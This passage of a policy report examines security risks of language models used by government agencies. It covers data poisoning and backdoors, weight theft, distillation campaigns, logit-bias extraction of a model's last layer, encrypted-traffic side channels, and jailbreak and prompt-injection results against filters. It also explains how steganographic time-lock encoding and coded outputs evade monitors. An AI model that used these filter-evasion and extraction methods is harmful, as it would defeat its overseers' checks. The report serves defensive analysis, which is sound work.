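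Provenance records show where data came from and who changed them. Natanzi and Tang also recommend parts lists for models, based on the component lists that software companies already keep. Such a list could name the original model, the datasets, the adapters and the version of every program involved. These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem, because the ministry can see which of its systems used a poisoned dataset. They offer less protection beforehand, because naming a web archive as a source does not show that its billions of pages are harmless.

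Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to replace a bad model. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. But every new supplier brings more people who could plant a backdoor. Suppose each of four suppliers independently has a 2% chance of delivering a compromised model. The chance that at least one does is about 8%, while the chance that all four do is less than one in six million. An agency benefits from the lower probability if it compares several models' answers before an important decision, which multiplies the cost of each answer. If it sends each task to only one of the models, adding suppliers makes it more likely that some tasks will go to a compromised one.

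The models also aren't fully independent of each other. Developers collect much of their training text from the same web, so one set of poisoned pages could end up in several suppliers' training data.

### Shared models and section 1513

NSPM-11 also requires defence, energy and intelligence leaders to start joint exchanges of AI data and models by 3 October 2026. Agencies are to use them for shared tasks across multiple enclaves (separately secured parts of a network).

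If one agency contributed a poisoned model to an exchange, others might adopt it because a trusted partner had already approved it. Pooled training data would carry a similar risk. Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that clean examples from ten agencies would not weaken the effect of poisoned examples from an eleventh. No public evidence shows that a poisoned model or dataset has spread this way. The memorandum's paragraph on the exchanges does not describe how agencies should check what they share.

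A well-run exchange could also limit the damage. One expert team could scan every model before release, which few agencies could afford to do alone. If the exchange recorded which agencies had downloaded each version, it could tell all of them to withdraw a bad one on the same day. Agencies that shared models informally would have no such record.

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning and other supply chain risks, insider threats, tampering, theft, staff training and continuous monitoring. It applies to training data, source code and evaluation software as well as model weights. Its strictest requirements, which are for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

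The Pentagon must then make the framework binding on contractors through its procurement rules or a similar measure. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could help the department prepare for insiders and outsiders who poison a model's training data. But section 1513 does not specifically require signed files, parts lists or backdoor scans, so its value depends on what the Pentagon writes into the framework. The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment.

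The law required a progress update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself. Its requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon.

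## Copying the model, rehearsing against it and reading its traffic

Section 1513 also covers theft, because an adversary can learn a lot from a model without altering it. If a thief can query a copy without limits and see the probability of every token, they can run a program to search for prompts that make a forbidden answer more likely. The thief can also fine-tune the copy. Natanzi and Tang note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the thief may end up with a version that refuses very little.

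The ministry's version is more useful to a spy than the public model because it may have memorised parts of the old letters. If the ministry started from an open model, a spy who steals its version can download the original and compare the two. Suppose the spy tries "the ministry will pay at most" with each round sum from £100,000 to £1 million. If fine-tuning made one of those sums much more probable than the others, the spy has a good guess at the ministry's limit.

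### Stealing the weights

Large models are easier to carry away than their cost suggests. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), suppliers typically store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. A model with 520 billion weights therefore takes up 260 to 520 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Criminals already steal more data than that over networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and another case in which thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

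A supplier can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, 520 gigabytes would take six days to copy, which gives the supplier time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, but they don't stop an employee who can carry the weights out on a drive.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 2 keeps out professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should resist organised criminals and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. RAND concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

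A company that supplies models for secret work has to expect attacks by states. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard covered criminal groups but excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. There is little public evidence of how much suppliers' security has improved since then. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships that help companies secure their most advanced AI. These may include staff vetting, joint attack exercises, better protection of data centres, and research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". But the partnerships are only for "willing" companies, so a supplier can decline.

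Moving a model onto a classified network protects that copy, but the supplier usually keeps another, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to reach. If the ministry's own fine-tuned weights exist only on government servers, however, the ministry can protect them as well as it protects the files used to train them.

### Capturing a device

Soldiers and inspectors sometimes work where there is no network, so an agency may put a smaller model on a laptop, vehicle or drone. Anyone who captures the device gets the model's weights and any documents stored on it, and can study them for months.

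Encryption protects the weights on a device that is switched off, provided the key is stored elsewhere. But the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Secure hardware can keep the key in a chip that releases it only to approved software and erases it if someone opens the case. This would stop most thieves, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and an intelligence service can afford a good laboratory. The agency could instead keep the key on a remote server and withhold it from a missing device. The device would then stop working whenever it lost its connection, even though the model is stored on it so that it can work without one.

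Anthropic's threat report describes a similar case, in which a suspected Russian espionage group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Without capturing a drone, the group learned the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. The case shows that a state-linked group will work hard to take apart AI software built for use in the field, although it did not involve a language model.

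The safest device contains only what the agency can accept losing. It could run an unmodified public model with a small set of documents for one mission, but the user would then work without the agency's fine-tuning and most of its files.

### Reconstructing part of a model through questions

Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary customers could recover some of a commercial model's weights by questioning it. They targeted the model's last step. A language model first turns a prompt p into an internal list of h numbers, g(p). It then multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

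scores = W × g(p)

The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest Llama model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for many random prompts will find that, after the first 4,096 sets, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker learns h from this number, and h indicates the model's size. The attacker can also recover W from the same scores, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

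No commercial service showed customers all the scores. But some reported the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias B to the score of any token they chose. A large enough bias pushes an unlikely token i into the top five, next to the token r that normally comes first. If y is a reported log probability and z an original score, then

zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

The attacker can repeat this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time.

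With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the value of h for two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both values. They did not extract the full layer from either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

The layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights in the smallest Llama. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications.

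OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Each defence has a drawback. Removing the bias setting takes away a control that some customers use to shape a model's output, and adding noise to the scores makes them less useful. Preventing customers from combining biases with log probabilities makes the attack ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires the supplier to track queries across all accounts, since an attacker can open several. A ministry can switch these features off for officials who only need text, though its own developers might still want them.

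An attacker may get more practical use from a copy of the encoder, the program that turns passages into embeddings for a document search. *Can't Hide Behind the API*, a 2024 paper, reports that small models trained on the output of commercial encoders could mimic them accurately and cheaply. It also suggests that an adversary could use such a copy to write passages that rank highly in the original search. The person who forged the grant rules could then test the forgery on the copy and revise it until it ranked first.

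### Distillation campaigns

Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. Its September figures, given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI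 Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), were larger again:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure in EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
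| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting these campaigns, so the table doesn't show exactly how fast they grew.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations in a joint advisory that named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

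Anthropic linked accounts to companies through network addresses and request records, and in two cases traced them to particular staff. This is good evidence that the campaigns took place. How much the campaigns contributed to the Chinese models is less certain, since neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured it. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

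Rate limits on each account would barely have slowed these campaigns. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. Those in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy official might also send. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller behind it opened another, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. Limits work better on a closed government system, where each account belongs to an identified person and users can't open accounts in bulk.

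Anthropic has had more success by limiting what each exchange reveals. Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). The company now restricts access to the reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it and tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data.

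These measures also burden legitimate users. Some developers had to rewrite their software, and the filter blocks up to 0.1% of harmless requests. On a platform where 500,000 people each send ten requests a day, it could block 5,000 harmless requests daily. The company also gave up what it called meaningful revenue from distillers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that distillers can instead buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to block than direct questioning.

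A watermark can help a supplier prove that someone copied its model. The supplier makes the model choose slightly more often from a secret half of its vocabulary. In ordinary text, about 500 of every 1,000 tokens would come from that half, give or take 16. If a rival's model keeps producing 550, the rival probably trained it on watermarked answers. Rewriting the answers before training weakens the pattern, and the supplier can get this proof only after the copy has been made.

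The agencies' advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A supplier that wrongly suspects a government account might therefore send an agency bad answers without telling it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can degrade a system they depend on without their knowledge. A supplier could exempt government accounts, but that would make a stolen government password very valuable to a distiller.

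In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the administration would work with AI companies to identify distillation campaigns (PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). NSPM-11's partnerships are meant to cover "malicious distillation attacks" as well as theft. Shared intelligence should help a supplier recognise a campaign that has already hit another company. But distilling a public model does not reveal an agency's files, so this help mainly protects the suppliers' lead and keeps hostile actors from obtaining strong models without safeguards.

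### Practising on the public version

An adversary can often practise attacks without stealing or distilling a model, because many government models, including those on GenAI.mil, are versions of ones that anybody can use. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. If agencies close that gap, officials will get better tools, but the public models that attackers practise on will also match the government's more closely.

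Practicing on the public version of the model lets an attacker avoid most of the failures that might expose them. Suppose a new hostile letter has a 0.1% chance of working on the ministry's assistant. An attacker who tests letters on the ministry will fail about 1,000 times for every success, and someone may notice. If the attacker tests them on the public version and sends only one that works there, the ministry sees very few failures. Even if attacks transferred to the ministry's assistant only as often as they did to the most resistant of the other models Dziemian and colleagues tried, the attacker would need to send two or three letters on average to succeed.

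Two versions of one model should share more weaknesses than models from different companies do, but nobody seems to have published a test of how many attacks on a public model also work on its government version.

An older experiment suggests that related models share weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of odd text that made those models answer forbidden requests. The same strings worked on several commercial models, and much better on OpenAI's than on Claude. The researchers suggested that the difference arose because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If they were right, a distilled copy is also useful for rehearsing attacks on the original.

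Further training can stop a prepared attack from working. In Anthropic's September browser test, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 all failed against Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 was a new model from a developer that trains specifically against injections. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on old letters is teaching it style, and has no reason to expect the same protection. That training would probably disrupt strings of odd text, which depend on the model's exact weights, more than a plausible request in plain English, which depends on its general tendency to be helpful. Fine-tuning can also weaken the supplier's safety training, which would make the government's version easier to attack than the one the attacker practised on.

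The attacker still has to guess how the ministry has set up the model, such as its instructions, its tools and the documents a search will return. The ministry can keep these details private, although an insider could reveal them. It can also collect attacks that work on the public version and try them on its own version, which would provide the missing measurement for at least one system.

Suppliers can watch for rehearsals on their public services, but rehearsals are hard to find. One may take only a few thousand requests, whereas the distillers sent millions and still mixed them with other customers' traffic. If the ministry uses an open model, the attacker can practise offline, where the supplier cannot monitor the requests.

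### Reading encrypted traffic

An adversary can sometimes tell what an official is discussing with an assistant without breaking the encryption. Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text in each message but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

Anyone who can watch the connection can therefore see the size of each message and the pauses between messages. Answers on the same subject tend to use similar words, so they produce similar sequences of sizes and pauses.

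In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 commercial models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 versions the classifiers had not seen.

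Someone watching a network cares about precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two across all thresholds into one score, on which guessing would get about 50%. The classifier scored above 97% on traffic from 17 of the 28 models. It scored 82% to 84% on traffic from Google's Gemini models, perhaps because they send many tokens at a time.

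The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch a fifth of those conversations with 100% precision. This projection is very uncertain because the tests seem to have been small. The published figures imply that each test included only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, since a single false alarm cut the projected precision from 100% to about 10% when the observer caught half of the conversations on the topic. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000, in which case nearly all the conversations the observer flagged would be about something else. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections, but they also expect attacks to improve with more data and longer conversations.

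A spy who already has a target has better odds. A foreign service watching one trade negotiator's connection might want to know whether tonight's questions concern the quay. It may think the chances are even beforehand, so it would learn a lot from a fairly accurate classifier. It can prepare by asking the public version of the same model about quays and recording the traffic.

The spy must still be able to observe the connection. Classified networks make that difficult, but officials may use hotel Wi-Fi when they travel. In the Russian case that Anthropic describes, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Government officials were among the people it was most interested in. Anthropic does not report that the group analysed anyone's AI conversations.

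McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, which benefited less than most models:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data; pauses still visible |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

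These reductions matter when the topic is rare, even though they look small. In the main test, Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, but an observer trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have had a projected precision of only 2.3%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods. Padding protects the negotiator less, because the negotiator's conversations are not hidden among thousands of others. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk.

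The researchers began warning suppliers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other suppliers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding in their fixes. The published scores date from before the fixes, so they may not describe an agency's current service.

Shared servers can leak information in a similar way. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which an attacker sent prompts and timed the responses to learn about other users' prompts. This works because the software responds faster when it can reuse work it has just done. Giving each group of users a separate cache prevents this but makes the service slower or more expensive.

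An agency can get much stronger protection by not streaming answers. The server can wait until an answer is complete, pad it to one of a few standard lengths and send it at a fixed interval after the question. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, an official who wants a 500-token answer has to wait at least ten seconds before seeing any of it. Someone watching the connection can still tell when the official asked a question and roughly how long the answer was.

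## Why filters and tests cannot catch everything

An agency cannot stop adversaries from practising attacks on a public model. But it can check the text that enters and leaves its own assistant, and test the assistant by attacking it before adversaries do.

An input filter examines text before the model receives it. In the transport ministry, it would check the official's request, the port manager's letter and the passages from the document store, and block or flag anything that looked like an attack. An output filter examines the model's answer before it reaches a user or a tool, and might hold back a draft that contained the ministry's highest sum. The simplest filters search for fixed patterns, such as nine-digit numbers. Because attackers can reword a request endlessly, many filters are themselves language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.

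A filter has to be fast because the user is waiting, so developers tend to use a smaller model than the one they are protecting, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains. An attacker can then hide an instruction in a puzzle that the large model can solve but the small one can't. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this weakness but could double the cost of every request.

In a red-team test, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find out which attacks work. Britain's AI Security Institute runs these tests on commercial models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers sent one system thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for a lethal mixture. They also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

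### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and none of the defences proved robust.

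In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

Spotlighting, a method Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters in the study failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of legitimate mail.

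These attackers had a large computing budget, and in the automated tests of filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider writing to a ministry would have neither advantage. The rates therefore show what a well-equipped attacker can achieve, not what an average one will. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But the result does not depend on one team's methods, since Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%.

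### How layers raise an attacker's costs

The best evidence in favour of filters comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with an older system that filtered inputs and outputs separately. Testers had beaten it by scattering a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program, or by telling the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Neither the question nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so the researchers built a filter that examines the two together.

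The final system has two stages. First, a probe that uses little compute checks the protected model's internal activity in every exchange. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate model, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious flaw but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse.

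One flaw in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that this version is stronger than the previous one, where testers found five in 569,000. At the earlier rate, they would have expected about 1.7. Outside the official contest, experts who used automated tools and put in substantial effort also found general jailbreaks for the earlier version. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

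Getting past a filter can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of the disguises on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. This matters much more to someone who needs expert help with a weapon than to someone who wants the ministry's limit for the quay, since even a weakened model can copy out a number.

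*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of breaking four models. Working with the nonprofit FAR.AI, the researchers assembled 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, and an expert chose 500 more. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as explosives or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
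|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 estimate comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which credits the two stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. GenAI.mil offers versions of both Grok and Gemini, but the researchers tested the public services, and the government's versions may have different safeguards. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind that beat the 12 published defences, so a skilled attacker might pay less than the estimate.

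Safeguards have improved quickly where developers have worked on them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But protection is uneven even within one model. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says testers needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological questions but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

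Suppliers focus their filters and tests on weapons and hacking, where the danger from users is the same for every customer. No supplier has trained a filter to recognise that the ministry's limit for the quay is secret. The ministry would have to build that filter and pay for its own testing.

Adding layers helps most when they fail on different inputs. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate models' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate model, which helps explain why the probe worked well in combination with one. But an attacker who adapts will search for inputs that both filters miss, so an agency should not count on the 0.25% figure.

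### A filter weaker than its model

Some models cannot be protected by any fast input filter, however well developers train the filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* using a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its creator can finish quickly but everyone else can finish only slowly.

To make one, the author multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a starting number r, and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The result is

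r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help. The author knows the primes, so can take a shortcut. With the small numbers n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings modulo 77 give 16. Knowing that 77 is 7 × 11, the author can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16.

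An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. Without the key, the encrypted instruction looks like a string of random digits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can have a small model write an ordinary-looking request using this string in place of those numbers. The target model works back from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without enough time to do the squarings cannot tell this request from an innocent one.

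The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent requests vary enough to hide a message in. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. A companion theorem shows that some harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from harmless ones even to a filter with more computing time than the model, provided the filter still cannot solve the puzzle.

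Neither theorem shows that anyone could attack Gemini or Claude this way. Ball and colleagues designed their target model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They give no failure rate for real systems. The input theorem also does not cover defences that use the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. But it does rule out any guarantee that a small external filter will make every model safe, whoever trained it. A dishonest supplier could build a model like the one in the proof, just as it could plant an undetectable backdoor.

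### Judging an answer by its meaning

An output filter that has to judge what an answer means faces a different difficulty. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two results about such filters. The first uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls into a chosen category. No filter can therefore identify every malicious program that a model might write. This result assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones.

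Their second result covers answers of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user asks for, and that the filter has no record of which codes the user knows. Under their strict rule, a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

Suppose the filter allows "The quay looks splendid in spring" and forbids "The ministry will pay £400,000". Some code turns the second sentence into the first. If the port manager has that code, the first sentence reveals the ministry's limit, so the filter should have forbidden it too. The same argument applies to every sentence the filter allows. A filter that follows the rule must therefore either forbid everything or allow everything.

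Filters can still catch ordinary leaks, which the theorem doesn't address. A port manager without the code learns nothing from a remark about spring. An attacker usually has to describe the code to the model first, so an input filter may catch it, and models make mistakes with complicated codes unless they have a tool for running programs. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that attackers seldom know in advance which answers will get past a filter. They would have to use a general method such as encryption, and an agency could block any answer that looks encrypted.

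Both papers concern worst cases. Engineers routinely accept the risk of a rare worst case when the hazard is something like a storm, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest input and can reuse it. The proofs should not be used to estimate a real system's failure rate. That evidence has to come from experiments, in which attackers needed nothing as elaborate as a time-lock puzzle. The testers who renamed dangerous chemicals succeeded with a simple code of the kind that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

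### Twenty thousand false alarms for 19 attacks

Even a filter that catches nearly every attack can be hard to use when attacks are rare. All the inputs to this example are assumptions:

- Officials send 20 million prompts a week, or ten each for 2 million people, which is close to the weekly number of GenAI.mil users that Graham reported.
- Twenty of the prompts are attacks.
- The filter catches 95% of attacks.
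- It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts.

The filter catches 20 × 0.95 = 19 attacks and misses one. It also flags 19,999,980 × 0.001, or about 20,000, harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the agency needs about 42 full-time staff, who must stay alert through all the false alarms.

If the agency let the filter block prompts without human review, officials would lose one legitimate request in a thousand, which many would tolerate, but nobody would investigate the 19 attacks. A false alarm rate of 0.05%, as in Anthropic's trial, would still produce 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless prompt in a million.

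Grouping alarms by account helps more. If false alarms were independent, only about 90 of the 2 million users would set off two or more in a week, and a small team could check them all. In practice the number would be higher, because officials who write about security every day would trigger the filter repeatedly. An attacker who has practised elsewhere and sends a single prompt would set off at most one alarm, so the team would not check that account.

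A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little new. Anthropic still trained another filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The company already set its filters to refuse some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it had made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

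### What a clean test result shows

Fable 5 had gone through far more testing than most agencies could arrange. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff. None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, but the Amazon bypass, which was narrower, came to light within three days of release.

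Simple arithmetic shows how little a clean result can rule out. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from those an assistant will receive, and it handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At the assumed 20 million prompts a week, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 6,000 failures a week. The true number might be zero, but the tester could not conclude that from this test. To lower the upper limit to one failure a week, the tester would need about 60 million trials without a failure.

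Even this limit holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't. A random test is likely to miss a rare prompt that makes the assistant disclose the ministry's limit, just as it would miss a backdoor's trigger. But an attacker who has found such a prompt can use it repeatedly.

In the FAR.AI results, only 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of the combinations the expert chose from the same techniques. For Grok 4.5, the share was 6% for random combinations and 77% for the expert's. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert attacks succeeded against much the same models and subjects. Random testing can therefore show an agency where a system is weak, but badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker will succeed there.

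Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much an agency should trust a passed test depends on who the testers were, how long they tried, and whether they could adapt their attacks. They advise companies to give human testers the details of every defence, because a system that is safe only while its design stays secret is vulnerable to any insider. An agency would also have to test its own assistant, with its own tools and files, and repeat the tests after each update.

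### The comparison with human staff

Some officials leak secrets too, by falling for fraudulent emails, gossiping or selling what they know, and governments still employ them. It may seem unfair to expect more from a model, especially as prompt injection resembles the tricks fraudsters play on employees. Red Hat also makes this comparison.

A program can send an assistant 500 versions of a request in minutes. A grants clerk who got 500 calls from the same fraudster in one afternoon would become suspicious long before the last one. But if each request to the assistant starts a new conversation, the model has no record of the earlier attempts, and only the surrounding software can connect them.

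A clerk can also disclose only what they have seen or can find, and might take weeks to read a few hundred files. An assistant with broad permissions can search 50,000 documents in seconds, for thousands of people at once.

Assistants that run the same model share its flaws, so one hostile letter can work on many of them, while a story that fools one clerk may make another suspicious.

In some respects a model is safer than a human employee. It has no debts or grudges for a foreign intelligence service to exploit, and a log can record everything it receives and writes. It is also quicker to fix, because all its copies share the same weights. Anthropic deployed its new filter to all Fable 5 users within three weeks, while no ministry could retrain its whole staff in that time.

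Governments vet their staff, limit each person to the files the job requires, and ask for a second signature on large payments, so that one clerk's mistake does limited damage. An agency removes that limit when it gives one AI assistant the combined access of all its clerks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks does not restore the limit, because an attack it misses can still use all of that access.

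## Restrictions that reduce the risk and the work they rule out

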